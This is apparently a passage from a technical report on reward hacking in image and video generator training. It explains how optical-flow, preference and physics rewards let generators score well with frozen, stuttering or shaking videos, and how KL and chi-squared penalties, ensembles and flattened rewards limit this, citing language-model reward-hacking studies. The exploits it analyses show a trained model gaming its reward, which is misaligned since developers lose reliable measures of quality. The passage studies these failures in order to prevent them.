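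$$y(t)=\frac{f}{Z}\Big(Y_0-\tfrac12 gt^2\Big)$$

where $f$ is now the camera's focal length and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. To a camera at floor level, a toy half a meter up and one meter away looks the same as a toy twice as large, twice as high and twice as far away. The near one lands after 0.32 seconds and the far one after 0.45, about two frames later at 16 frames per second. If the simulator happened to use the near toy, the reward penalizes a perfectly good fall of the far one.

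### The constant-acceleration residual

Rewarding the law of motion itself would avoid this problem, because both toys obey it. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, tried this with a method called NewtonRewards. They also used Open-Sora, fine-tuned on 50,000 simulated clips of objects falling, flying after a throw, or sliding up or down a ramp. In all of these motions the forces stay constant, and therefore so does the acceleration $a$. With $\Delta t$ the time between frames, the velocity $v$ satisfies

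$$v_{t+1}=v_t+a\,\Delta t,\qquad v_t=v_{t-1}+a\,\Delta t$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first eliminates the acceleration:

$$v_{t+1}-2v_t+v_{t-1}=0$$

RAFT's flow $\phi_t$ is the displacement from one frame to the next, which is approximately $v_t\,\Delta t$. NewtonRewards therefore penalizes

$$\mathcal R=\lVert \phi_{t+1}-2\phi_t+\phi_{t-1}\rVert_2^2$$

which the researchers call the residual. A ball that falls 4, then 6, then 8 pixels has a residual of 8 − 12 + 4 = 0. But eliminating $a$ also eliminated gravity. A ball that accelerates upward or falls at a tenth of the proper rate passes as well, and so does a ball that never moves, since 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.

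A still scene may have a lower loss than correct motion. The derivation is for a single object, but the loss compares flow at the same pixel positions in successive frames, over the whole image. Suppose a small ball moving 6 pixels per frame covers a given pixel only in the second of three flow estimates. The flow at that pixel is 0, 6, 0, so the second difference is 0 − 2(6) + 0 = −12, which the loss penalizes even if the ball is falling correctly. A still or empty scene has no such penalty at any pixel.

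To prevent this solution, Le and colleagues added a second term. They pass the generated and simulated videos through V-JEPA 2, a video-recognition network, and penalize differences between the resulting features. They call this conservation of mass, reasoning that an object's appearance indicates its material and weight. In practice, the term compares the generated video with a reference video, and a vanished object would make the features differ.

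They then trained a version without the appearance term. The next table compares this version with the full method and with the flow reward from *PISA Experiments*. In this table, the errors measure how far the speed and acceleration of the object's center are from those in the simulated video, and mean velocity is how fast things move in the generated videos.

| Training, as reported by Le and colleagues | Acceleration error | Velocity error | Position error | Mean velocity |
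|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 3.32 | 0.279 | 0.110 | 0.102 |
| Flow compared with simulation | 2.72 | 0.280 | 0.104 | |
| Residual alone | 2.53 | 0.274 | 0.106 | 0.034 |
| Residual and appearance | 3.04 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.071 |

With the residual alone, mean velocity fell by two thirds and objects vanished from some videos. Yet this version had the lowest acceleration error. Its relative improvement, averaged over five measures, was 8.10%, compared with 9.75% for the full method and 7.61% for the flow comparison. Someone who relied on these scores without watching the videos would have ranked it second.

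The way the benchmark calculates acceleration probably contributes to this. It takes the difference between successive changes in the object's position and divides by the squared time between frames. At 16 frames per second, that multiplies every wobble in the position by 256. A moving object with a slightly unsteady outline therefore gets a large error, while a motionless object has no wobble, so its error is just the true acceleration.

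Other measurements complicate the account of a generator that simply learned to freeze. Training on the residual alone reduced its vertical part from 0.00114 to 0.00033 but nearly doubled the horizontal part, from 0.00051 to 0.00099. The full method reduced both, to 0.00051 and 0.00019, so it satisfied the law of motion better overall than training on that law alone. Residual-only training evidently produced a partial and rather poor version of the motionless solution. The full method also slowed motion by 30%. Its lower velocity error suggests that some of this slowing corrected excessive movement, but Le and colleagues don't report the mean velocity of the simulated videos, which would confirm whether it did.

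Still videos can also score well on rewards that don't use optical flow. *PAVXploreRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a generator to predict what a robot's camera will show after a series of actions. V-JEPA 2 made its own prediction from the first frame and the actions, and the reward increased as the generated video came closer to that prediction. This reward tended to favor static videos, so the researchers subtracted a fraction of the score the same video would get if the robot had done nothing. V-JEPA 2 had helped prevent frozen videos in NewtonRewards, but there it compared the output with a finished simulation that contained the right movement.

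### Motion collapse in video editing

Video editors also use RAFT to measure flicker. When an edit changes a blue coat to red, the person wearing it should keep walking and the coat shouldn't flicker. A common measure is RAFT's warping error, which applies the color loss from *Motion Guidance* to neighboring frames, so two identical frames have essentially no error.

Li and colleagues call the resulting loss of movement "motion collapse." In the held-frame test described at the start of the report, holding every second frame lowered the warping error from 33.20 to 23.39. The test covered 120 clips from eight editing programs, and in every case a clip with suppressed motion had the lowest warping error.

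A stuttering video scores better than a smooth one because the error grows more slowly than the size of the jumps between frames, so fitting the same movement into fewer, larger jumps lowers the average error. Holding every second frame makes half of the neighboring frames identical, so they contribute almost nothing, while each remaining pair spans twice as much movement. The average would stay the same if the error of those pairs also doubled, but the reported averages imply an error of about 46.8, which is only 1.41 times the original. With every fourth frame held, the jumps are four times as large and the implied error is only 1.94 times the original.

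Developers usually combine several scores. Li and colleagues tested a composite of three, which measured how well the edit followed the instruction, how much of the source it preserved, and how consistent the frames were. The composite chose a clip with suppressed motion in 97% of cases. Removing the consistency score lowered this to 62%, so the two remaining scores, which measure appearance, did little to prevent such choices. They barely changed when frames were held, and small differences decided the ranking.

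Twenty-five people cast 500 votes on which of two clips carried out the editing instruction better. They rejected held frames almost every time. Another comparison used clips made by repeatedly warping the first frame of an edit with RAFT's flow from an unrelated video, which gave smooth movement of the wrong kind. People rejected these clips in every vote, whereas the composite agreed with the majority on only 60% of them. People evidently want movement that belongs to the scene, which a score for the amount of movement can't measure.

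#### Training on the scores

In the fine-tuning runs described earlier, training on the composite reward removed motion from one generator and added it to another. The researchers tested three other rewards on the same two generators (the editing program UniVideo and the video generator CogVideoX-2b). VideoScore is a network trained to predict human ratings of videos, and the last row of the table is the researchers' own reward.

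| Reward, as reported by Li and colleagues | Change in motion, UniVideo | Change in motion, CogVideoX-2b |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | −61% | +19% |
| VideoScore | −21% | −42% |
| "RAFT flow" | −35% | −88% |
| Motion-aware reward | +1% | +9% |

The UniVideo figures cover only clips that had real motion to begin with. The reported significance level of 0.016, from a test in which every clip favored the new reward, implies that there were only six. The CogVideoX-2b figures come from eight clips. The RAFT reward reduced motion in all eight, so the direction of the effect is clear, but the percentages are rough.

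The paper gives no formula for its "RAFT flow" reward, so the largest loss of motion in the table is hard to interpret. The reward probably doesn't favor large flow, since that should have increased motion. It also can't be the separate term that compares the edited video's flow with the source's, because adding that term to a preference reward increased UniVideo's motion by 12% under fine-tuning and 52% under latent optimization. Warping error, or something close to it, fits best. If so, the same network can remove or add motion, depending on whether the score rewards agreement between neighboring frames or agreement with a moving reference.

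Best-of-N selection avoided this loss, but none of its candidates resembled the held or frozen clips. A larger or more varied set might have included some that did.

#### A reward that receives frame differences

The researchers' own reward is a vision-language model that predicts human preferences, with an extra input. In its original form, the model carried almost no information about mild stuttering. A simple classifier trained on its internal features could tell original clips from fully frozen ones 96.2% of the time, but from clips with every second frame held only 52.9% of the time, about as often as guessing. The extra input is the change between neighboring frames,

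$$\Delta_t=\tanh(x_{t+1}-x_t)$$

which needs no flow estimator. Training then taught the model to prefer original edits to clips with held frames and to clips with invented motion.

The new reward scored the original higher in every held-frame test, and in 91% to 100% of tests with kinds of suppression absent from its training data. One of these slowed the clip to a fifth of its speed by blending neighboring frames. DINO's consistency score was higher for the slowed version than for the original in 97.5% of cases, so smooth slow motion, like stuttering, can satisfy such a score. The new reward was less reliable on the false motion from unrelated videos, where it matched people's judgments 77% of the time.

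It doesn't work by favoring movement. Across the original edits, the amount of motion had a correlation of −0.10 with its scores and −0.09 with people's ratings, neither reliably different from zero. People's ratings did correlate, at 0.40, with how closely an edit's motion followed the source.

### Paying for movement directly

A generator that makes videos from text has no source clip to follow. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, therefore rewarded the flow itself. Their training method needs only the scores of finished videos. It takes a generated video $x_0$, mixes it with noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_t$, and adjusts the generator's velocity $v_\theta$ to minimize

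$$\tfrac12\Big[r\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t)-(\epsilon-x_0)\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t)-v_{\text{anchor}}(x_t,t)\rVert^2\Big]$$

As in other score-only methods, the weight $r$ is positive for videos that score above their prompt's average and negative for those that score below it. The second term keeps the generator close to an anchor, such as its original version. The main video runs set $\beta$ to zero, which removed this term.

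Wan2.1-1.3B was trained on three combinations of rewards. The first uses VideoAlign, which learned from human preferences and scores agreement with the text, motion quality and visual quality separately. The second replaces the visual quality score with HPSv3, and the third adds a RAFT reward. Dynamic Degree, one of the automatic video tests in VBench, measures how much videos move.

| Rewards, as reported by Choi and colleagues | Dynamic Degree | VBench overall |
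|---|---|---|
| None | 54.17 | 76.02 |
| VideoAlign | 2.78 | 71.04 |
| VideoAlign and HPSv3 | 5.56 | 80.39 |
| VideoAlign, HPSv3 and RAFT | 75.00 | 84.13 |

The second row of rewards shows that an overall score can hide a loss of motion. Adding HPSv3 raised the score above the untrained generator's, although the videos had almost stopped moving. Motion also fell in Fu and colleagues' runs on HPSv3 alone, with Dynamic Degree dropping as low as 4.86.

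Motion disappeared even though both of these combinations included a score for motion quality. Li and colleagues had tested the motion-quality score of VideoReward, which comes from the same paper as VideoAlign. It rated a clip with suppressed motion highest in 98% of cases, and its average rose from −0.65 for original clips to −0.13 for frozen ones. A score that mostly penalizes bad motion will favor a frozen clip because the clip contains no bad motion.

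The RAFT reward uses eight pairs of neighboring frames, spread through the clip. For each pair $k$, it averages the size of the flow over the fastest 5% of pixels to get $m_k$, and then computes

$$R=\frac18\sum_{k=1}^{8}\min\!\Big(\frac{m_k}{\tau},\,1\Big),\qquad \tau=\frac{6\min(H,W)}{256}$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the video. At 480 by 832 pixels, $\tau$ is 11.25 pixels per frame. Using only the fastest pixels lets a small moving object earn the full reward, so the whole picture doesn't have to move. Movement beyond $\tau$ earns nothing more.

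#### What a Dynamic Degree of 75 proves

Choi and colleagues don't say how VBench measures Dynamic Degree, but it probably uses RAFT too. If it does, the rise to 75.00 mainly confirms that the generator learned to produce large flow as RAFT estimates it. The rise would be weak evidence that the movement looks natural, just as a low FID is weak evidence of good pictures when the generator trained on Inception's features. A motion measure that doesn't use optical flow, or a panel of viewers, would be a better test, but the researchers report neither.

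The score is also coarse. Every Dynamic Degree figure from the paper's own runs on Wan2.1 is a multiple of 1/72, which suggests that the benchmark counts how many of 72 videos pass a threshold. There would then be 39 moving videos from the untrained generator, 2 and 4 from the two preference combinations, and 54 from the combination with RAFT. The collapse and the recovery are too large to be chance. The improvement over the untrained generator is less certain, because that generator already scores 65.28, or 47 of 72 videos, with classifier-free guidance, which developers normally use.

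Other VBench scores give the result some support. Consistency of the main subject rose from 91.78 for the untrained, unguided generator to 98.31, and image quality rose from 54.75 to 72.02, so the movement didn't come from scenes becoming incoherent. These tests are also automatic, and the preference rewards may account for much of the gain, but recovering motion at least didn't require giving up the properties those rewards had improved.

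#### The bounded version

For SkyReels, a generator that animates a starting picture, the researchers changed the reward in two ways. First, they subtract the median flow of the whole frame from $m_k$, which leaves the speed of the fastest pixels relative to the typical pixel. With $m$ the average of this difference over the eight pairs, the new reward is

$$R=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{m-3}{5-3},0,1\Big)\cdot\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{8-m}{8-5},0,1\Big)$$

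where clip limits a value to the range from 0 to 1. The reward is zero up to 3 pixels per frame, rises to its maximum at 5 and falls back to zero at 8. At 4 or at 6.5 pixels it is 0.5. The original version stops paying for extra speed, but it doesn't discourage it, so a generator loses nothing by making everything race across the screen. The bounded version takes the reward away again.

Velocity matching raised Dynamic Degree on SkyReels from 64.63 to 72.36, but training with two other algorithms on the same mixture of rewards lowered it to 47.56 and 51.22. Those two runs scored slightly higher on HPSv3 and on VideoAlign's motion-quality measure, so they may have reached a different compromise between the rewards. In a further run at higher resolution and with different reward weights, velocity matching also lowered Dynamic Degree, from 54.10 to 49.19. Rewards that favor stillness can therefore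 outweigh a reward for motion, depending on the algorithm and the weights.

### Jitter and camera shake

Rewarding stillness produces frozen videos, so rewarding movement might produce shaky ones. The first version of the RAFT reward would allow this. Its formula uses only the size of the flow and never compares one pair of frames with the next, so it does not penalize reversals of direction. For example, a clip could repeatedly shift a still photograph 12 pixels to the right and then 12 pixels back. Every pixel would have a flow of 12, which is more than 11.25, so the clip would earn the full reward although nothing in the photograph moves.

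Subtracting the median closes this loophole, because when the whole frame shakes, the fastest pixels move no faster than the typical one and the difference is zero. The bounded version still gives the maximum reward to an object that vibrates 5 pixels back and forth against a still background, provided the object fills at least a twentieth of the frame.

A learned reward can have the same weakness. Li and colleagues trained theirs on examples of false motion, which they made by randomly shifting each frame by up to 6 pixels in each direction and rotating it by up to 2 degrees. The finished reward preferred the original clip to the shaken one every time. When they left these examples out of training, it did so only 53% of the time, although it still detected held frames perfectly. They didn't train a generator on the weaker reward to see whether its videos would begin to shake.

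Trained generators may also produce jittery videos, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for freezing. Le and colleagues describe jitter in a video of a cube sliding down a ramp, after training on the flow reward from *PISA Experiments*. That reward is higher when the video's flow matches that of a smoothly moving reference, so jitter should lower it. The jitter is therefore more likely to come from imperfect optimization than from the generator exploiting the reward. The same reward reduced acceleration error by 18% across the benchmark, which suggests that jitter was not widespread.

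The generator that Choi and colleagues trained on the first RAFT reward could easily have exploited it. Its score on VBench's flicker test, where higher means steadier, fell from 98.95 to 97.25, the lowest of the ten systems and settings compared. Its score for smooth motion barely changed, from 98.48 to 98.44. More movement might lower a flicker score even when the movement is natural, so the drop is at most weak evidence of jitter. Neither score fell on SkyReels with the bounded reward.

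One reason for the difference may be that the other rewards in the mixture also favor freezing over shaking. Preference scorers seem to rate still videos highly, so a generator that freezes scores well on several rewards, while one that shakes gains on the RAFT reward and probably loses on the rest. This protection against shaking depends on the weights and on whether the scorers can detect it. The constant-acceleration residual would penalize shaking more directly. If a frame alternates between moving 12 pixels right and 12 pixels left, its acceleration changes by 12 + 24 + 12 = 48 pixels, which the residual squares at every position. Adding that residual to a reward for movement would penalize both stillness and vibration, but it would also penalize a dancer or a bouncing ball, whose acceleration does change.

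## How well drift limits, ensembles and hardened rewards work

Flow-GRPO's KL penalty preserved most of its generator's image quality without lowering the final reward, but FLUX.1 lost a good deal of quality under the same method. A short derivation shows why a penalty that works well can fail when it is weakened slightly.

### What a KL penalty allows

Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the probability that the reference model produces output $x$, $p(x)$ the trained generator's probability, $R(x)$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Training maximizes

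$$J(p)=\sum_x p(x)R(x)-\beta\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

Now define

$$p^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $R(x)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$J(p)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,p^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at $p=p^*$. The ideal generator therefore multiplies each output's reference probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales. *GARDO* compares two outputs, which cancels $Z$:

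$$\frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(b)}=e^{(R(a)-R(b))/\beta}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}$$

Suppose some outputs are exploits, which score high without being good. Suppose also that the reference model produces them with odds of one in a million, and that they score 0.5 higher than everything else.

| $\beta$ | Multiplier $e^{0.5/\beta}$ | Exploits among the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 148 | 0.015% |
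| 0.05 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 0.04 | 268,337 | 21% |
| 0.025 | 485 million | 99.8% |

Exploits make up half of the outputs at $\beta = 0.5/\ln(10^6)$, or about 0.036. A developer who finds clean pictures at 0.05 and then halves $\beta$ to speed up learning would get almost only exploits. The safe value also depends on the rarity and advantage of exploits that nobody has found yet, so the developer can't calculate it in advance. It makes sense to lower $\beta$ in small steps and have people check the pictures after each step.

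Doubling the reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a $\beta$ that worked for one reward may fail for another with a wider range. Many score-only methods also divide rewards by their standard deviation within each group. This changes the balance between reward and penalty as if $\beta$ had been multiplied by that standard deviation, so the penalty weakens as the rewards in a group become more alike.

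The penalty suppresses rare outputs whether they are good or bad. Suppose the example also includes a genuine improvement with odds of one in a thousand and an advantage of 0.3. At $\beta=0.05$, the ideal generator produces 28% improvements and 1.5% exploits. At $\beta=0.025$, it produces 25% improvements and 75% exploits. Raising $\beta$ above 0.05 would reduce the exploits further but also suppress most of the improvements.

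A drift penalty can limit how much a generator improves. *GARDO* trained generators on prompts for one to nine objects and tested them on prompts for ten. Before this training, the generator drew ten objects correctly 1% of the time. After 2,000 steps, it did so 28% of the time without the penalty and 9% with $\beta=0.04$.

The formula describes the end of training, but real runs stop earlier. With 24 pictures per prompt, a one-in-a-million exploit appears about once in 42,000 groups, so a short score-only run may never find it. A longer run may gradually make similar outputs more common until it finds the exploit. A short run without exploits is therefore weak evidence that the same $\beta$ will be safe in a long one.

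### Heavy tails and the chi-squared penalty

The exploits in the example all had the same advantage. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows. It proves that with such errors, a generator can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model, without any improvement in true quality.

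This happens because KL divergence grows only logarithmically as the targeted outputs become rarer. Moving a small share $q$ of the outputs onto a set with reference probability $\pi$ adds about $q\,(\ln(q/\pi)-1)$ to the divergence. Suppose the chance of an error larger than $t$ is $1/t^2$. Errors above a million then have a probability of $10^{-12}$, and moving 0.1% of the outputs there adds about 0.02 to the divergence while raising the average reward by at least 1,000. Targeting errors above a billion makes the gain a thousand times larger but raises the divergence only to 0.034. Almost all the outputs stay as they were, so true quality barely changes.

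Kwa and colleagues found no sign of heavy tails in the language reward models they tested. A reward between 0 and 1, such as text accuracy, can't have heavy tails. Its bounds rule out unlimited gains but still allow an advantage of 0.5.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) argue in *Correlated Proxies* for a penalty that charges much more for rarity, the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2=\sum_x \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\Big(\frac{p(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}-1\Big)^2$$

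Their argument starts from the correlation $c$ between the reward and true quality on the reference model's outputs. Measure both in standard deviations from their reference averages. The reward then equals $c$ times true quality plus $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times an error $W$, which has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with quality. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, training can raise the average of $W$ by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so

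$$\text{gain in quality}\;\ge\;\frac1c\Big(\text{gain in reward}-\sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

If reward and quality have a correlation of 0.8 and the reward rises by one standard deviation, quality must improve as long as $\chi^2$ stays below about 2.8. A limit on KL divergence gives no such guarantee, because $W$ can have a heavy tail. If exploits grow from one in a million outputs to 2%, KL rises to only about 0.18, but $\chi^2$ rises to about 400.

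The ideal generator under this penalty multiplies reference probabilities by a factor that grows linearly with the reward. In the worked example, $\beta=0.025$ would raise exploits from 1 to 11 in a million, and halving $\beta$ would raise them to 21 in a million. The two penalties use different scales, so equal values of $\beta$ aren't equally strict, but the sudden transition no longer occurs. The improvement would also grow only from 0.1% to 0.7% of the outputs.

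Laidlaw and colleagues report that chi-squared penalties reduced reward hacking more than KL penalties did in several settings, including language-model training. None of these settings involved an image generator, and estimating $\chi^2$ for a diffusion model would be hard. If training shifts each Gaussian sampling step by a fixed amount, $\chi^2$ equals $e^{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}-1$, so a KL divergence of 5 corresponds to a $\chi^2$ of about 22,000. Estimates from a few samples would be very unreliable.

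### Penalizing only doubtful outputs

*GARDO* keeps the KL penalty but applies it only to the pictures whose rewards look least trustworthy, about 10% of them. Each picture gets a doubt score, which is the share of the batch it beats on the reward minus the average share it beats on two other scorers, the aesthetic score and ImageReward. For example, a picture that beats 95% of the batch on a text-accuracy reward but 20% and 40% on the other two scorers gets a doubt score of 0.65.

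The method also replaces the reference model with the current generator whenever the two have drifted far enough apart, or after a set number of steps. A third change rewards variety by multiplying each positive advantage by the picture's distance from its nearest neighbor in the group, measured with features from DINOv3, a later version of DINO. Negative advantages stay the same, so bad pictures aren't rewarded for being unusual.

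The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps. HPSv3 and PickScore played no part in training.

| Training, as reported by *GARDO* | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.60 |
| Penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
| Selective penalty, updated reference | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 19.98 |
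| The same, with the variety bonus | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

The full method reached the same reward as unpenalized training and avoided most of the damage, though its HPSv3 score was still below the untrained generator's. With the ordinary penalty, the generator had the best HPSv3 score but learned more slowly. In runs on lettering, the full method reached a text accuracy of 0.92 and an HPSv3 score of 9.75 after 600 steps. By step 1,400, accuracy had risen to 0.96, but HPSv3 had fallen to 9.51.

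The results don't separate the selective penalty from the updated reference, which carries a risk of its own. If training reaches the optimum before each replacement, then after $k$ rounds

$$p_k(x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{kR(x)/\beta}$$

Two rounds at $\beta=0.05$ therefore give the same result as one round at 0.025, where exploits had taken over. The selective penalty might catch these exploits, but only if the other two scorers rate them poorly. In Hong and colleagues' test, the aesthetic score was higher for the faulty picture more often than for the clean one, so it may do little to flag malformed objects.

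*GARDO* also tested a simpler change, which was to stop dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. With no penalty applied, this raised the HPSv3 score slightly, from 6.73 to 6.91 on GenEval and from 8.11 to 8.32 on lettering.

### Keeping the starting noise ordinary

Latent optimization leaves the generator's weights unchanged, so it needs a different kind of limit. In *Tuning-Free Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) adjusted the starting noise and the fresh noise added at each sampling step. They traced some of the resulting bad pictures to noise that a Gaussian distribution would almost never produce. The denoiser never learned to handle such noise, so its errors grow.

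High probability density is a poor test for this. A list of zeros has the highest density of any Gaussian noise vector, but nobody will ever draw anything close to it, because nearly all real samples lie far from zero. Tang and colleagues instead cut the noise into $m$ short vectors $z_i$ of $k$ values each and check their average and covariance. For real Gaussian noise,

$$\Pr\!\left[\Big\lVert\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\Big\rVert>M\right]<2e^{-mM^2/(2k)}$$

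and a similar bound holds for the covariance. The method adds the logarithms of both bounds to the reward, averaged over random reorderings of the noise, so that improbable noise costs something.

Stable Diffusion's starting noise has 16,384 values, or 8,192 pairs. If optimization raises every value by 0.05, a twentieth of a standard deviation, the average of the pairs has a length of about 0.071. The probability of an average that large in random noise is at most 0.00007, so the check easily detects the shift even though no single value looks unusual.

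Tang and colleagues tested the method with rewards that contradict the prompt, such as brightness for "black rabbit". Without the check, the rabbit often lost its black color. The check made the reward rise a little more slowly, but CLIP and another image-text scorer rated the pictures as closer to their prompts at the same brightness. The check made less difference with ordinary preference rewards. When the team optimized the aesthetic score, the check kept two held-out preference scores from falling.

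In *MIRA* (2025), Zhai, Singh and colleagues object that limiting the noise is not enough, because a tiny change to it can produce a very different picture. They penalize an estimate of how far the distribution of pictures has moved from the one the original noise would give. On prompts for animals, the distance from ordinary pictures, measured with CLIP features, was 0.063 with their penalty and 0.281 with Tang and colleagues' method. In a study, 100 participants preferred the pictures made with the penalty in 80.3% of comparisons. On a larger generator, SDXL, this fell to 55.8%.

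Part of that preference may come from weaker optimization, since both methods ran for the same number of steps and the new penalty left the aesthetic score lower. Comparing them at equal reward, as in the black rabbit comparison, would separate the effect of the type of limit from the effect of its strength. The drift estimate is also only a rough measure, because it can be negative and a true KL divergence can't.

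Neither method does much to prevent degenerate solutions, such as the loss of motion that Li and colleagues saw with latent optimization. Tang and colleagues explicitly exclude shortcuts among outputs that look normal.

### When several scorers help

An ensemble can reduce an exploit's advantage, leaving less for the penalty to offset. Suppose an exploit gains 0.5 on one of five scorers and nothing on the others, so its advantage in the average is 0.1. At $\beta=0.025$, an exploit that starts as one output in a million would rise to about 55 in a million. With the vulnerable scorer alone, it would rise to 99.8% of outputs. If two of the five scorers share the weakness, the figure is 0.3%. If all five share it, the ensemble changes nothing.

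Taking the minimum of the five scores is stricter. An exploit gains nothing if even one scorer is immune to it, so the minimum is better when exploits are specific to single scorers. But a single faulty scorer can then block good pictures. An outdated object detector, for instance, could reject correct pictures in an unfamiliar style however highly the other scorers rated them. The scores also need a common scale, since otherwise the scorer with the lowest values always determines the result.

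Averaging is better suited to ordinary random error, but shared error limits it too. If each scorer's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the average of $N$ scorers has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}\Big)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, five scorers reduce the variance by 40%, and no number of scorers can reduce it by more than half.

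*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested two kinds of ensemble on language models. In one, the members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. In the other, they were pretrained separately. Both kinds reduced reward hacking relative to a single scorer, and separate pretraining worked better. Some hacks survived in every ensemble because all the members made the same mistake.

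Image and video scorers can miss the same failure even when they learned from different preference data. When Choi and colleagues trained Wan2.1 on both VideoAlign and HPSv3, which have different training data, its videos nearly stopped moving. Adding a reward based on RAFT helped because RAFT measures motion between frames, which the other two scorers had missed. Adding one simple check for a known failure would probably help more than adding another preference scorer.

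A small comparison by Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, also suggests that each extra scorer helps less than the last. They trained generators on HPSv2 and PickScore together, then added an aesthetic score. The held-out ImageReward score went from 1.197 to 1.198 with one training method and from 1.217 to 1.192 with another.

Extra scorers can also slow learning of the main task. *GARDO* found that text accuracy rose much more slowly when the reward was a mixture of 80% text accuracy, 10% aesthetic score and 10% ImageReward than when the last two were used only to decide which pictures to penalize. This is the most direct evidence for using an ensemble to detect doubtful outputs instead of adding its scores to the reward. However, the comparison measured speed and doesn't show which approach gives better pictures at equal accuracy.

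### Flattening the reward

Robust classifier guidance and E-LPIPS both changed the perception model or its inputs to make it harder to exploit. Adversarially training a preference scorer would need a lot of computation and human judgments. Kim and Sim keep the scorer as it is and train on its lowest value near each picture:

$$\tilde r(x)=\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho} r(x+\delta)\;\approx\;r\Big(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\lVert\nabla r(x)\rVert}\Big)$$

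A score that depends on a fragile pattern drops sharply when the picture changes slightly, so the pattern earns less. For small $\rho$, the flattened reward is approximately

$$r(x)-\rho\,\lVert\nabla r(x)\rVert$$

which subtracts a charge for steepness. In practice, the method generates a picture, moves it a short distance in the direction that lowers the score fastest, and uses the scorer's gradient at the new point.

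The second half of the method does the same with the generator's weights $\theta$. It moves them slightly in the direction that lowers the reward, generates the picture with the altered weights, and applies the resulting update to the original ones. This favors generators whose whole neighborhood scores well over those that depend on a precise setting. The combined objective is

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[r\big(x_0(\theta+\epsilon_\theta)+\delta\big)\big]$$

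where $x_0(\theta+\epsilon_\theta)$ is the picture from the altered weights and $\delta$ the change to the picture.

Kim and Sim added each half separately to four reward-gradient methods, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the generator and HPSv2 as the reward. The table gives ImageReward scores, on which the generator scored −0.069 before reward training.

| Method, as reported by Kim and Sim | Original | Flattened over pictures | Flattened over weights | Both |
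|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-LV | 0.126 | 0.182 | 0.157 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 0.032 | 0.453 | 0.511 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 0.794 | 0.868 | 0.882 | 0.932 |
| DRTune | 0.842 | 0.878 | 0.853 | 0.903 |

Each half helped with every method, and the two together helped most. The gains on PickScore were less consistent. With DRTune, either half alone lowered the score from 21.91 to 21.83, and the combination gave 21.92. In tests on Stable Diffusion 3, changing the size of either step by a factor of ten made little difference, and ImageReward stayed between 1.171 and 1.207.

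However, the training reward rose along with the held-out scores. With AlignProp, it went from 24.93 to 32.02 on the main test set, so flattening may have made training more effective in general as well as reducing hacking. A comparison at the same reward would help distinguish the two effects. Seventeen people who compared pictures also favored the flattened versions, but the researchers consider that study too small to be conclusive.

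Their evidence that steepness causes hacking is also suggestive. During one training run, steeper rewards coincided with lower held-out scores, with correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. Both steepness and held-out scores change as training proceeds, so they would be correlated over one run even if neither affected the other.

The step over pictures is also very small. The best setting was a Euclidean length of 0.01. Spread evenly over a 512 by 512 color picture with values from 0 to 1, a step of that length changes each value by about 1/350 of a brightness level. It might weaken very fine patterns, but it can't remove the reward for anything a viewer could see, such as a number written in the picture or a video that has stopped moving. A single downhill step may also miss the true minimum if the score rises and falls over even shorter distances.

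### Updating the reward during training

A reward that keeps learning can respond to visible exploits as well as invisible ones. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) first measured how a fixed reward failed on Wan2.1-1.3B. Their scorer used a small network to rate noisy latents directly from the video generator's internal features. This saved the compute needed to turn latents into video, but left a very short path from the generator to the reward.

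With no other restraint, the reward reached about 0.95 within 20 updates. The videos blurred by step 15, developed grid-like artifacts by step 24 and collapsed by step 100. With ordinary training on real videos added as a restraint, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742 over 1,000 steps, while Dynamic Degree, a measure of motion, fell from 68 to 28 and image quality fell from 67.9 to 64.2. The consistency of the main subject rose slightly, as it usually does when movement stops.

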